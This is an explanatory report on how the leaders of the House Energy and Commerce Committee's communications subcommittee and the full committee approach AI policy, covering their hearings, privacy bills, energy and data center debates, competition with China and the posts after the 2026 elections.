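# AI positions of the leaders of the House Communications and Technology Subcommittee: Latta, Hudson and Matsui

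## The subcommittee, its leaders and its authority over AI

The Subcommittee on Communications and Technology handles federal law on telephones, broadband, broadcasting and the radio spectrum in the US House of Representatives. It is one of six subcommittees of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, or "full committee". The full committee says it dates to December 1795 and has the broadest jurisdiction of any authorizing committee in Congress. Authorizing committees write the laws behind federal programs and agencies, while other committees set their yearly budgets.

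The House has no standing committee for artificial intelligence. An AI bill goes to whichever committee handles the law it would change, which for much of technology law is Energy and Commerce. Since 2023, two Republicans have chaired that committee's communications subcommittee, Bob Latta of Ohio and then Richard Hudson of North Carolina, while Doris Matsui of California has led its Democrats. Their views on AI matter, though less than the subcommittee's name might suggest, because other parts of the committee handle many of the best-known AI disputes.

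Each Congress lasts two years. The 118th Congress began in January 2023, the 119th began in January 2025, and the 120th begins in January 2027. The party with more House seats holds the majority on the committees and chairs them. The minority party's senior member on a committee or subcommittee is called the ranking member.

### What the subcommittee oversees

In January 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2025) assigned the subcommittee, among other subjects, cybersecurity, communications privacy, liability protection for internet services, and every aspect of the Communications Act of 1934. The subcommittee also oversees several agencies, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The FCC licenses spectrum and regulates telephone, cable and broadcast companies. The NTIA, an office of the Commerce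 Department, advises the president on telecommunications and runs BEAD, the $42 billion program to extend high-speed internet.

Several AI questions fall under the subcommittee's authority, including the use of AI inside networks. Phone companies already use it to reduce interference between radio signals and prevent outages. Spectrum rules written for older equipment may help or hinder that use, and the FCC writes those rules under laws that start in this subcommittee.

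The subcommittee's authority over AI also extends to robocalls. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls, so a caller generally needs the recipient's consent before using one. Congress could tighten or loosen that law, and the subcommittee would normally be the first to consider a bill to do so.

The liability protection is Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers libel produced by a chatbot, since the words come from the company's own system rather than from a user. A bill to settle this would amend the Communications Act and so fall to this subcommittee, which gives its chair some influence over one of the larger questions of AI liability.

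### Which AI questions go elsewhere

Most disputes about AI as a consumer product belong to the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade, which handles consumer protection and commercial practices. In the 118th Congress it was called Innovation, Data, and Commerce, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee gave it jurisdiction over consumer privacy, data security, product liability and motor vehicle safety. A national privacy law, rules for self-driving cars and the safety of chatbots sold to the public all fit better there than with the communications subcommittee. Both subcommittees have some claim to privacy, but the communications subcommittee's share concerns communications services.

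Other subcommittees also handle data centers. The Energy Subcommittee covers their demand for electricity, and in September 2026 the Environment Subcommittee took up draft bills on their use of water. The Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations examined the risks of AI chatbots in November 2025.

Only the full House Energy and Commerce Committee handles all of this. Its chairman in the 119th Congress, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, said at a June 2025 hearing that its jurisdiction covers "almost every layer of the AI tech stack" (*AI in the Everyday*, 2025). He meant the power supply, the fiber and wireless links, the data and the applications built on top.

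The larger decisions on AI are made outside the subcommittee, as the proposed state AI moratorium shows. In May 2025, the full committee approved this House proposal to bar states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, as part of a budget reconciliation bill. The Senate can pass such bills by simple majority, where most bills need sixty votes in practice, but they can't include provisions that are not budgetary. The Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee held the committee's hearing on state AI regulation that month. Hudson chaired neither that hearing nor the full committee's session on the proposal. He and Matsui each had one vote on it as members of the full committee.

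### What a chair and a ranking member can do

A subcommittee chair's main power is over the agenda. The chair calls hearings, presides over them and invites most of the witnesses. Members take testimony at hearings but do not vote. Bills advance at markups, where members propose amendments and then vote on the text. The chair has a large say in which bills get a markup.

That power is limited. A bill that clears the subcommittee goes to the full committee, which must also approve it before it can reach the House floor. The full committee's chair can also skip the subcommittee, as happened with the state AI moratorium. House rules allow a committee to delegate its subpoena power to its chair but make no such provision for subcommittee chairs. Subcommittee chairs also share hearings with the full committee's chair. In 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee announced a communications hearing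 in the names of Guthrie and Hudson, and one on a federal privacy law in the names of Guthrie and Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who chairs the Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee.

A ranking member cannot schedule hearings or markups. House rules entitle the minority to call its own witnesses, and by custom the ranking member usually picks one for each panel. At a markup, the ranking member can offer amendments, but the majority can vote them down. The ranking member's leverage comes mainly from negotiation. Most bills need sixty votes in the Senate, so a House majority that wants a bill to become law generally needs some votes from the other party. A chair who can use reconciliation, which avoids the sixty-vote requirement, has much less reason to bargain.

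### Who has held the posts

| Post | 118th Congress (2023–2024) | 119th Congress (2025–2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee chair | Bob Latta (R-Ohio) | Richard Hudson (R-North Carolina) |
| Subcommittee ranking member | Doris Matsui (D-California) | Doris Matsui (D-California) |
| Full committee chair | Cathy McMorris Rodgers (R-Washington) | Brett Guthrie (R-Kentucky) |
| Full committee ranking member | Frank Pallone (D-New Jersey) | Frank Pallone (D-New Jersey) |

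Latta entered the House in 2007 and first worked on AI through legislation on self-driving cars. In 2017 he sponsored the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have set national rules for self-driving vehicles and preempted (overridden) state rules on their design and performance. The House passed the bill, but the Senate did not. Latta was the subcommittee's senior Republican from 2019, first as ranking member and then as chairman.

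Latta gave up the chair at the end of 2024. He became chairman of the Energy Subcommittee, which deals with the power supply that data centers need, and kept a seat on the communications subcommittee, as the roster in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Guthrie Announces 119th Energy and Commerce Republican Subcommittee Assignments* shows. After 2024 he therefore spoke about AI as a senior member and no longer on behalf of the communications subcommittee.

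Hudson, his successor, has served in the House since 2013. During both Congresses he also ran the National Republican Congressional Committee, which raises money for Republican House candidates.

Matsui has represented Sacramento since 2005. In 2020 she was one of the two lead House sponsors of the CHIPS for America Act, a bill to subsidize American semiconductor factories. Congress enacted much of it in later laws. She and Guthrie have also co-chaired a caucus on spectrum policy, so an exchange between them is not necessarily a partisan dispute. Guthrie chaired the Health Subcommittee before he took over the full committee in 2025.

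McMorris Rodgers, who left Congress in January 2025, spent much of her chairmanship working on a national privacy law. She and Pallone had backed a privacy bill in 2022, which the full committee approved by a wide margin, but the full House never voted on it. Pallone has been the committee's top Democrat since 2015 and chaired it from 2019 through 2022. In 2019 he wrote the House version of a law that requires phone companies to verify that a caller's number is genuine. The law is now one of the main federal tools against robocalls.

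### The subcommittee's two AI hearings

The subcommittee has held at least two hearings explicitly on AI, one under each Republican chairman. Latta presided over the first, "Leveraging AI to Enhance American Communications", on November 14, 2023. It covered the use of AI in communications networks and services, but the leaders also discussed general AI policy. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two weeks earlier. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *House Energy and Commerce Committee's Communications and Technology Subcommittee Holds Hearing* (2023), Matsui welcomed the order and McMorris Rodgers criticized it, while Latta, McMorris Rodgers and Pallone all called for a national data privacy standard. A law setting that standard would have had to start in a different subcommittee.

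Hudson held the second, "AI in the Everyday: Current Applications and Future Frontiers in Communications and Technology", on June 4, 2025. Twenty-nine of the subcommittee's 31 members attended, counting Guthrie and Pallone, who sit on it by virtue of their full committee posts. There were four witnesses:

- Chip Pickering, chief executive of INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and telecommunications companies
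- Ronnie Vasishta, senior vice president for telecoms at the chipmaker Nvidia
- Jim Shea, chief executive of DeepSig, which makes AI software for radio signals
- Asad Ramzanali, director of AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group

Three of the four witnesses came from industry or its trade association, which suited the official subject. Hudson opened with ordinary uses of AI, from ride-share routing to the National Football League's schedule, and asked what fiber, wireless capacity and data storage its growth would require. He did not present a bill in his opening. Guthrie talked about filtering spam calls.

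Matsui still used part of her opening statement to attack the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which the House had passed less than two weeks before as part of its reconciliation bill. The printed record also contains letters and statements on the moratorium from outside groups, including Consumer Reports and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which both opposed it. The bill had already gone to the Senate, so the subcommittee could no longer change it.

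A year later, on June 4, 2026, the subcommittee met on positioning, navigation and timing, the services that satellite systems such as GPS provide. POPVOX's *Committee on Energy and Commerce*, a hearing tracker, lists that session one day after the privacy hearing in Bilirakis's Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade subcommittee, which was the more important of the two for AI policy.

### The 2026 elections and the posts for 2027

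Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026. K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), a law firm alert dated a week after the vote, put their House gain at 40 seats or more and their coming majority at 250 or more of 435 seats. Both majorities take over on January 3, 2027, and will then have the power to subpoena, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Their list of the inquiries Democrats have announced has separate headings for AI companies, chips and data centers.

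Hudson lost his own seat, in North Carolina's 9th District, to Richard Ojeda, a retired Army major and former West Virginia state senator. With 116 of 169 precincts counted, Ojeda led 51.4 percent to 48.6, according to *Richard Ojeda Projected to Unseat Richard Hudson, Win Election to U.S. House* (Koh, 2026). Hudson conceded on November 4 while about 6,000 votes behind, though the Associated Press had reportedly not yet called the race, according to *GOP Loses House Communications Panel Chairman Richard Hudson in Shocking Defeat* (Hearn, 2026). Within the week, an Associated Press article published by ABC News, *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect* (2026), treated the defeat as final and showed Ojeda arriving for new-member orientation on November 9.

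Matsui faced a fellow Democrat, Sacramento city council member Mai Vang, because California sends the top two primary candidates to the general election regardless of party. CBS News (2026) projected Matsui the winner. Latta will also return, according to *Rep. Bob Latta named projected winner in U.S. 5th District* (Adams, 2026), though as a member of the minority.

The Republicans lose both the subcommittee and full committee chairs in January, and they will need someone other than Hudson as their senior member on communications. The Democratic posts are less settled. Matsui is the obvious candidate to chair the subcommittee, but on November 18 Keith (2026), in *Matsui Puts Broadband Affordability, FCC Accountability at Center of Next Congress*, wrote only that she "could take the gavel". Matsui named affordable broadband and holding the Trump administration to account as her priorities.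 In July Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, called Pallone the full committee's "potential next chair" and reported his threat of a moratorium on building data centers, which is unrelated to the state AI moratorium.

K&L Gates expected members to make most of these choices informally in the ten weeks after November 10. The formal steps would follow in party leadership elections and in the rules the new House adopts. Guthrie remains chairman in the meantime. Each committee must then write an oversight plan for the new Congress. The House rule quoted in Hill Heat's *Energy & Commerce Oversight Plan* (2025) required that plan by March 1 of the first year. If the new House keeps that date, the Energy and Commerce Committee's plan for AI oversight should be public by the beginning of March 2027.

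## The Republican leaders' case for limited federal rules

Latta, McMorris Rodgers, Hudson and Guthrie all want American companies to build AI under few federal rules. They differ over where Congress should start. Latta and McMorris Rodgers wanted a national privacy law first, while Hudson talks mostly about networks and Guthrie about electricity and China.

Guthrie makes the argument most fully in *Dominance, Deployment, and Safeguards*, an essay for the Orrin G. Hatch Foundation's 2025 policy review. He writes that AI can shorten network blackouts, which could save lives during an emergency or a cyberattack. He cites a National Safety Council estimate that driver-assistance systems could save hundreds of thousands of lives in the coming decades. In health care, he says, AI could take over paperwork that slows treatment and research. If he is right, a rule that delays AI leads to avoidable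 deaths as well as financial losses.

The essay opens with China, which Guthrie sees as a threat to America's lead in AI. He writes that Chinese companies' technology is "nearly at parity" with that of American firms and that Beijing uses advanced computing for surveillance. He also expects China to use AI as leverage if other countries build on Chinese systems, as it already has with its hold on telecommunications equipment and critical minerals. He argues that heavy regulation, which he says has slowed European companies, would help China by slowing American ones, and that a "patchwork" of differing state laws would help China too.

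In *Opening Statement for Chairman Richard Hudson* (2025), Hudson credited a "light regulatory touch" with the rise of the internet and of America's most successful technology companies, and said AI "must be given the same opportunity".

The Republican leaders conclude that Congress should act only where existing law falls short. At the same hearing, Guthrie called for "principled guardrails where needed to address gaps in current law", according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript. His example was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law against publishing sexual images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI.

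The history of the internet only partly supports their case. Federal policy in the 1990s was permissive, and the companies that grew under it still dominate much of the world market. But Section 230, which helped them grow, was a federal rule that overrode state liability law. The permissive policy also left Americans without a general privacy law, which McMorris Rodgers tried to pass.

### A privacy law first: Latta and McMorris Rodgers

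In 2023, the Republican case included a larger role for Congress. At Latta's hearing that November, McMorris Rodgers agreed with President Biden that a comprehensive data privacy and security law should come first, according to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce chair critiques Biden's AI executive order*. But she objected to the rest of his approach, saying his executive order placed "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens" on developers. The order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government information such as safety test results. She preferred a "light touch and market-driven approach" with clear guidance for industry.

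Putting privacy first makes sense for someone who wants few AI rules. AI systems learn from large amounts of data, much of it personal, so limiting what companies may collect and use constrains AI without requiring a regulator to approve each model. McMorris Rodgers also saw a gap in the law. In *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at E&C's Sixth Hearing on Data Privacy*, she noted that federal privacy statutes cover particular kinds of data, such as health and financial records. She and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican on the committee, wrote an op-ed that Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* describes as a call for privacy legislation to set the stage for AI regulation.

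Latta joined the call for a national privacy standard, as Akin reported. His earlier bill on self-driving cars shows a similar preference for one national rule over many state ones. Otherwise, he kept closer to his subcommittee's subject. In a joint statement announcing an oversight hearing on the NTIA, he and McMorris Rodgers asked how AI "can strengthen our communications infrastructure" (Vote Smart, *Chairs Rodgers and Latta Announce NTIA Oversight Hearing*).

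Pallone also wanted privacy legislation first, though he wanted more in it. In December 2023, in *Pallone Opening Remarks at Hearing with Biden Administration Officials on Artificial Intelligence*, he called it the "bedrock" of AI regulation. He said it had to include data minimization, a rule that companies collect only the data they need, and algorithmic accountability, which makes companies answer for harm, such as discrimination, done by their automated systems.

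In April 2024 McMorris Rodgers and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. It included data minimization and gave people the right to see and delete their data. It also preempted most state privacy laws, which Republicans wanted, and let individuals sue companies that broke the rules, which Democrats wanted. Pallone supported the effort and pressed for stronger protection of children's data. McMorris Rodgers opened the subcommittee's markup on May 23 by describing personal identity as "at the very core of what makes us human" (*Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at Innovation, Data, and Commerce Subcommittee Markup*, 2024). The subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee.

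A new version of the compromise bill in June dropped the draft's civil rights protections and its requirement that companies assess their algorithms for harm. The changes were meant to win over Republicans. Civil rights groups then withdrew their support, and House Republican leaders still objected, particularly to the right to sue. McMorris Rodgers canceled the full committee's June 27 markup shortly before it was due to start. Pallone praised her work and blamed the Republican leadership for interfering. The full committee never voted on the bill.

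McMorris Rodgers chaired the committee and had a Democratic partner in the Senate and Pallone's support, but her own party's leaders stopped the privacy bill, the one major federal rule that she and Latta had put first. Guthrie began again in 2025 with a privacy working group led by the committee's vice chairman, John Joyce of Pennsylvania. The group requested information on what existing privacy laws had done for consumers and what they had cost innovators and small businesses, according to a reply from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. Guthrie still supports a single national privacy law, but he raises it near the end of his essay, after energy, exports and the benefits of AI.

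### Guthrie on energy

Guthrie traces his focus on AI to a talk at the Library of Congress by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In April 2025 he told the full committee that he left the talk with "a sense of mission", according to Iyer's *Transcript* (2025), and compared leadership in AI to the dollar's status as the world's reserve currency. He then said, as he has repeated since, that America has the brainpower and the capital but lacks the energy and the right regulatory framework.

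Schmidt, a witness that day, said one likely estimate was that data centers would need another 29 gigawatts of power by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. An average American nuclear plant supplies about one gigawatt.

A year later, Guthrie gave energy even more weight. In *Chairman Guthrie Op-Ed*, published in April 2026, he called the need for power that operators can turn on at will the "main constraint" on winning the race. He blamed wind and solar subsidies and mandates for rising prices and a weaker grid. He cited a 28.8 percent rise in electricity rates under Biden in states with renewable energy mandates, but gave no figure for states without mandates, so the number doesn't show that the mandates were responsible.

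His remedy is faster permitting. In May 2026 he said he wanted to "reform the process, not the standard", according to Mackie's *Guthrie Pushes Summer Timeline for Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). One of the bills he cites is Hudson's Improving Interagency Coordination for Pipeline Reviews Act, which would strengthen the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's role in coordinating environmental reviews of interstate gas pipelines. The bill, which the House has passed, is Hudson's most concrete contribution to the Republican AI agenda, although it contains no rule on AI itself.

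Guthrie opposes a halt to building data centers. In The Ripon Society's *EC Chairman Guthrie Warns Without Permitting Reform America Will Lose the AI* (2026), he compared the moratorium proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to a ban on railroads in the 1880s. He added that a railroad from Shanghai to Beijing would have done America little harm, but Chinese data centers would affect it "tremendously". He conceded that opposition to data centers also comes from the right, and he would let local communities decide where data centers go. He defers less to states that want to regulate AI models, but the two positions are compatible because a large state's AI law can affect products sold nationwide, while a town's refusal affects one site.

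He will also accept a new federal rule on electricity bills. In June 2026 he said he wanted to write into law companies' pledge to pay for their own power, as Quiñones reported in *Guthrie doubles down on data center energy legislation* (2026).

This makes one part of the Republican argument harder to defend. If electricity is the main constraint on American companies, as Guthrie argues, then rules on privacy or model testing are a secondary problem, though they could still do damage.

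### Does Europe show what they say it shows?

Europe is the Republicans' main evidence that regulation drives away investment. At the Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Subcommittee's hearing in May 2025, Republicans attacked the European Union's AI Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. The month before, Guthrie said that Europe and the US had economies of similar size in 2008, and that he had read the American one was now about 80 percent larger. He blamed Europe's energy policy and its regulations, some of which he said were written to disadvantage American companies.

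His figure is about right for the countries that use the euro, measured in dollars. But the euro was worth about $1.47 on average in 2008 and about $1.08 in 2024, so the same output in euros converted to about a quarter fewer dollars in 2024. After inflation, the US economy still grew more than twice as fast as the euro area's over that period. The gap is real but much smaller than the 80 percent figure implies.

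Technology regulation can explain only part of it. The EU's general privacy law took effect in 2018. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the first bans took effect in February 2025. By then Europe had been through a debt crisis and, after Russia invaded Ukraine, an energy shock. It also has less venture capital than the United States and no single capital market of similar size.

There is better evidence for Guthrie's narrower claim that regulation can reduce investment and delay products. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology companies fell relative to investment in American ones after the privacy law took effect. Apple and Meta both held back AI features from the EU in 2024 and cited its rules. It is much less certain whether regulation explains why Europe has so few leading AI companies.

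US AI companies drew about $194 billion in venture capital in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the world total, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. Babin, a Texas Republican, chairs the House science committee. Light regulation may have helped to attract that money, but so did the cloud companies, chip designers and investors that America already had, so the size of the American lead doesn't settle whether federal rules should be limited.

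China also fits the theory poorly. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment, and it censors the chatbots' output. Yet Guthrie describes its companies as close to parity. Rules alone evidently don't prevent a country from competing in AI, though China's subsidies and huge home market may offset the burden of its rules.

### China: the TikTok law, the networks and the size of the lead

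Republican leaders accept much heavier federal intervention when the company is Chinese. McMorris Rodgers warned in 2023 that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to replace the US as a technological power, in *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at Innovation, Data, and Commerce Subcommittee Markup*. In March 2024 her committee voted 50 to 0 for a bill to ban TikTok in the US unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold it. The House passed the bill 352 to 65, with 155 Democrats in favor, and Biden signed a revised version in April. The law also bars a new owner from working with ByteDance on the algorithm that chooses what users see.

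Guthrie supported the sale on national security grounds, as R Street Institute's *Incoming Energy and Commerce Chair Guthrie backs AI innovation* noted. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it, and a joint venture led by American investors took over the US business a year after the ruling.

Hudson more often focuses on networks. In his 2025 statement he pointed to the release of the DeepSeek model as a sign of China's progress and said America's adversaries would use AI "to threaten our way of life". In July 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Hudson Announce Hearing on Protecting Communications Networks* listed "foreign threats, such as China", illegal robocalls and broadband as the hearing's topics. All six bills on the agenda had sponsors from both parties. Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, and August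 Pfluger, a Texas Republican, sponsored the AI for Secure Networks Act. Another bill, the QUIET Act, would make robocallers disclose their use of AI.

The discussion weighed AI's benefits for network security against its risks, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI, Cybersecurity, and the Expanding Threat Landscape*. Pallone (2026) shared the concern, saying in *Pallone Opening Remarks at Protecting Communications Networks and Improving Connectivity Hearing* that network security "continues to be a top priority".

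In December 2026, the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. A long delay in the US could erase a lead of a few months, so the gap supports the Republicans' sense of urgency better than it supports the word "parity".

Fewer rules aren't necessarily the best way to keep the lead. At the April 2025 hearing, Schmidt praised Congress for restricting China's access to chips, which limits what American companies may sell. He also asked for "light touch regulation around cyber and bio threats", so even the witness who shaped Guthrie's thinking supported some federal rules on the most dangerous uses. The burden of the rules matters more than their number. A disclosure requirement might take a developer very little time, while a long approval process could use up much of the lead.

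### After the September 2026 calls to slow down

In March 2026, Guthrie, who had already promised legislation, joined Speaker Mike Johnson and other Republican leaders in welcoming the Trump administration's proposed AI framework. Their statement, the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), said Congress "must take action" to give innovators certainty and protect consumers. Hudson did not sign it. At the April 2025 hearing, Guthrie had said investors struggle when rules may change every two to four years, so he wanted a framework that both parties could support. He supports limited regulation rather than leaving everything to the companies.

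In September the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development and for regulation, which undercut the familiar Republican assumption that Washington imposes rules on an unwilling industry. Johnson, answering for the House leadership, told CNN he favored a "partnership" with the companies (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that, after a White House meeting with AI executives on September 29, he promised Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" but committed to no bill. He pointed instead to the industry's own statement of principles. In the commitment they signed that day, the companies went a little further than he did, allowing that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

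Guthrie's and Hudson's views on a slowdown are harder to establish than Johnson's, but their earlier statements suggest they would oppose one. Guthrie's claim that China fills any void applies directly to an American pause, and Hudson told his subcommittee that the US "must continue to innovate". Neither argument rules out testing or disclosure, which need not stop development.

On September 1, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged Guthrie's committee to take up a proposal of that kind, a bill she had sponsored with Obernolte on transparency for the most advanced AI models. She called existing federal oversight "ad hoc, opaque and blunt", according to Whitford (2026), in *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*.

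## The Democratic leaders' case for federal protections and public investment

Like the Republicans, Matsui and Pallone want the United States to lead in AI, but they think leadership takes more than leaving companies alone. They argue that people rely on technology they trust, so rules that protect consumers also help the industry. Matsui adds that AI needs broadband, chips, research money and trained workers, and that the Trump administration has weakened the supply of all four. Pallone has focused on consumer protection and, since 2026, on the costs of data centers.

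At Hudson's June 2025 hearing, Matsui (2025) warned in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* that without guardrails "we will harm innovation by damaging consumer trust". Deposit insurance is a rough parallel. Savers put money in banks they know little about because the federal government guarantees their deposits.

So far, a lack of federal rules hasn't kept people away from chatbots. In November 2025, Pallone (2025) noted in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* that ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users and handled about 330 million queries a day from the US. Public distrust has slowed data center construction more than it has slowed chatbot use. Edwards (2026) reports in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that in the 2026 elections, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers and supported some restriction or ban in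 all but one. Because the industry needs local permission to build, it has a practical reason to want rules the public trusts.

### Matsui in 2023 and 2025

In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, for Latta's November 2023 hearing, Matsui (2023) gave three reasons for supporting President Biden's executive order. It required more openness from developers of models that could threaten national or economic security, provided for guidance on authenticating content to combat AI-enabled fraud, and addressed algorithmic discrimination through best practices and training. She also called for "broad, horizontal rules of the road", meaning rules that apply across industries, alongside rules for particular uses such as managing radio spectrum.

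Much of what Matsui praised was guidance that companies could ignore, and a later president could revoke the whole order, as Trump did. Lasting protections would require a law. She and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already introduced one, the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, in 2021 and again in July 2023.

The bill would bar online platforms from using algorithms that discriminate by race, sex, disability and similar traits, for example when deciding who sees job or housing ads. Platforms would have to tell users in plain language what kinds of algorithms they use and what data the algorithms use. They would also have to keep records for the Federal Trade Commission and publish yearly reports on how they moderate content. A task force of federal agencies would study algorithmic discrimination across the economy. Neither version got a committee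 vote. The first expired while Democrats held the House and Pallone chaired the full committee, so Republican opposition can't fully explain the lack of a vote.

By June 2025 the order had been revoked, and Matsui saw the administration as the main obstacle. She still wanted federal guardrails, but looked to the states for protections in the meantime. Her opening statement was mostly about infrastructure and skills, and didn't mention algorithmic bias.

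### Broadband and skills as AI policy

Matsui said at Hudson's hearing that "connectivity and artificial intelligence go hand in hand". She argued that networks run better with AI and that people need a good connection to use it. She therefore treated the BEAD broadband program as AI policy. She said states were close to starting construction when the administration froze the program and threatened rule changes that would undo their work.

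She also condemned the cancellation of nearly $3 billion in digital equity grants, which Congress had created to give people the skills and equipment to use the internet. California stood to lose $70 million. She believed the cancellation most affected rural residents, older people, people with disabilities and veterans.

Two days after the hearing, the NTIA changed BEAD's rules much as she had feared. It made states hold another round of bidding and gave satellite and wireless companies a better chance against fiber. The new plans left about $21 billion unspent, which Republicans counted as a saving. They also had a fair complaint about the old rules, because the program, which Congress created in 2021, hadn't connected a single home when Biden left office. In December 2025 Trump used BEAD to influence AI policy, which Matsui never intended, by ordering the Commerce Department to deny leftover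 BEAD money to states whose AI laws it judged too burdensome.

BEAD affects who can use AI more than who builds it. The program pays for connections to homes and small businesses, while technology companies generally pay for the fiber to their own data centers. People need reliable internet service, though not fiber, to use a text chatbot, and Matsui wants AI to benefit "us all, not just the few".

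She said tariffs were "derailing" the AI supply chain, which was partly right. Trump had exempted servers and chips from his broadest tariffs that April, but on the day she spoke, tariffs doubled to 50 percent on most imported steel and aluminum, which data centers need in large amounts. She also accused the administration of attacking universities and slashing research money. The administration had asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, though Congress later refused most of the cut.

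### Competing with China through research and open networks

Republican leaders cite China as a reason to move quickly on AI. Matsui did not mention China in either of her two hearing statements. The fullest reply to the Republican argument in June 2025 came from Asad Ramzanali, the witness from Vanderbilt, who had worked in the White House science office and, before that, for a member of the subcommittee. He spoke for himself, but his argument fits Matsui's closely.

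Ramzanali (2025), in *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, agreed that the US must stay ahead of China. He warned against reducing the contest to building ever larger versions of current models in data centers that use ever more energy. He argued that a lasting lead depends on public research, competition from startups, wide access to AI and limits on its harms.

He said China had announced a 10 percent increase in public research funding in 2024, while the US cut nondefense research funding by the same percentage. Federal agencies spent $3 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2024, and he noted that some experts recommend about ten times as much. Even the largest universities can't afford the computing power needed to work on large models. He therefore favored shared public facilities such as the National AI Research Resource, a small pilot program at the National Science Foundation.

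He also wanted to attract foreign researchers. Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Six of them were born abroad and the other two were children of immigrants. The example supports his case for immigration better than his case for public money, because all eight worked for Google, a private company. They did, however, build on decades of federally funded research.

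Ramzanali's argument about startups challenges the Republican claim that light regulation produces competition. He said Amazon, Microsoft and Google control two-thirds of the cloud computing market, and that they supply, invest in and compete with the companies that build AI models. He cited cases in which cloud providers gave priority for computing power to large companies they had invested in, ahead of smaller startups. If that is common, fewer rules may protect the largest companies from new competitors.

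America's narrow lead partly supports him. Its companies have more of the most advanced chips than their Chinese rivals, but that scale has not given them a long lead. They might have no lead without it, however, and research can take many years to produce results. Guthrie is mostly concerned with the next few years and Ramzanali with the next few decades. Congress could fund research and speed up power projects at the same time.

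The two men also draw opposite lessons from the railroads, which Guthrie invoked against a data center moratorium. Ramzanali pointed out that Congress outlawed discriminatory railroad pricing in 1887 and strengthened the regulator in 1906, through a law that an Iowa Republican on this committee drafted. The rail network kept growing until 1916, but the historian Albro Martin blamed the rate controls that followed the 1906 law for depriving the railroads of investment. Regulation did not stop the railroads from growing at first, and its later effects depended on how strictly the regulator used its powers.

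Matsui's most concrete work on competition with China concerns Open RAN. A radio access network, or RAN, is the equipment that links phones to the rest of a mobile network. Carriers have usually bought most of it from one supplier, because one maker's parts don't work well with another's. China's Huawei is the world's largest supplier, and the US has no comparable company. Open RAN uses open interfaces so that parts from different makers work together, which would let an American software company sell one component without building the whole system. It also lets outside developers add AI programs that manage traffic or save power.

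In 2020 Matsui, Pallone, Guthrie and Greg Walden, then the committee's senior Republican, sponsored the USA Telecommunications Act to pay for this work. Congress put the program into a defense law that took effect in January 2021 and gave the program $1.5 billion in 2022. The resulting fund, which the NTIA runs, has paid for research into AI that detects radio interference, according to Ramzanali. He said Huawei and China Mobile were also making progress with AI in radio networks.

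Open RAN has been slow to open the market. When AT&T announced a large Open RAN program in 2023, worth up to $14 billion, it chose Ericsson, the established Swedish supplier, as its main partner. The policy still offers carriers an alternative to buy, which a ban on Huawei can't do.

### Pallone's call for a data center moratorium

Pallone took up the issue of data centers through his work on consumer protection. After the 2024 privacy bill collapsed, he broadened his argument at the June 2025 hearing, calling for "common sense guardrails" against bad actors who use AI (Pallone, 2025, *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*). That December, House Democrats made him an ex officio co-chair of a new commission on AI, which covers subjects including its economic, safety and health effects (Route Fifty, 2025, *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy*).

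The same month, about 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on data centers. Lawmakers opposed the idea, according to E&E News' *Lawmakers oppose greens' call for data center moratorium*. In April 2026, at a hearing on AI and the electricity grid, Pallone blamed Republican government for higher power prices. Two months later he endorsed the moratorium, which surprised both parties.

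On June 24, Pallone called for a national moratorium on AI data centers at an Energy Subcommittee markup of bills on electricity costs. His remarks appear in House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026). He wanted the moratorium to last until there was a way to ensure that data centers don't harm the nation's air and water or raise its power bills. He didn't say whether it would cover projects already under construction.

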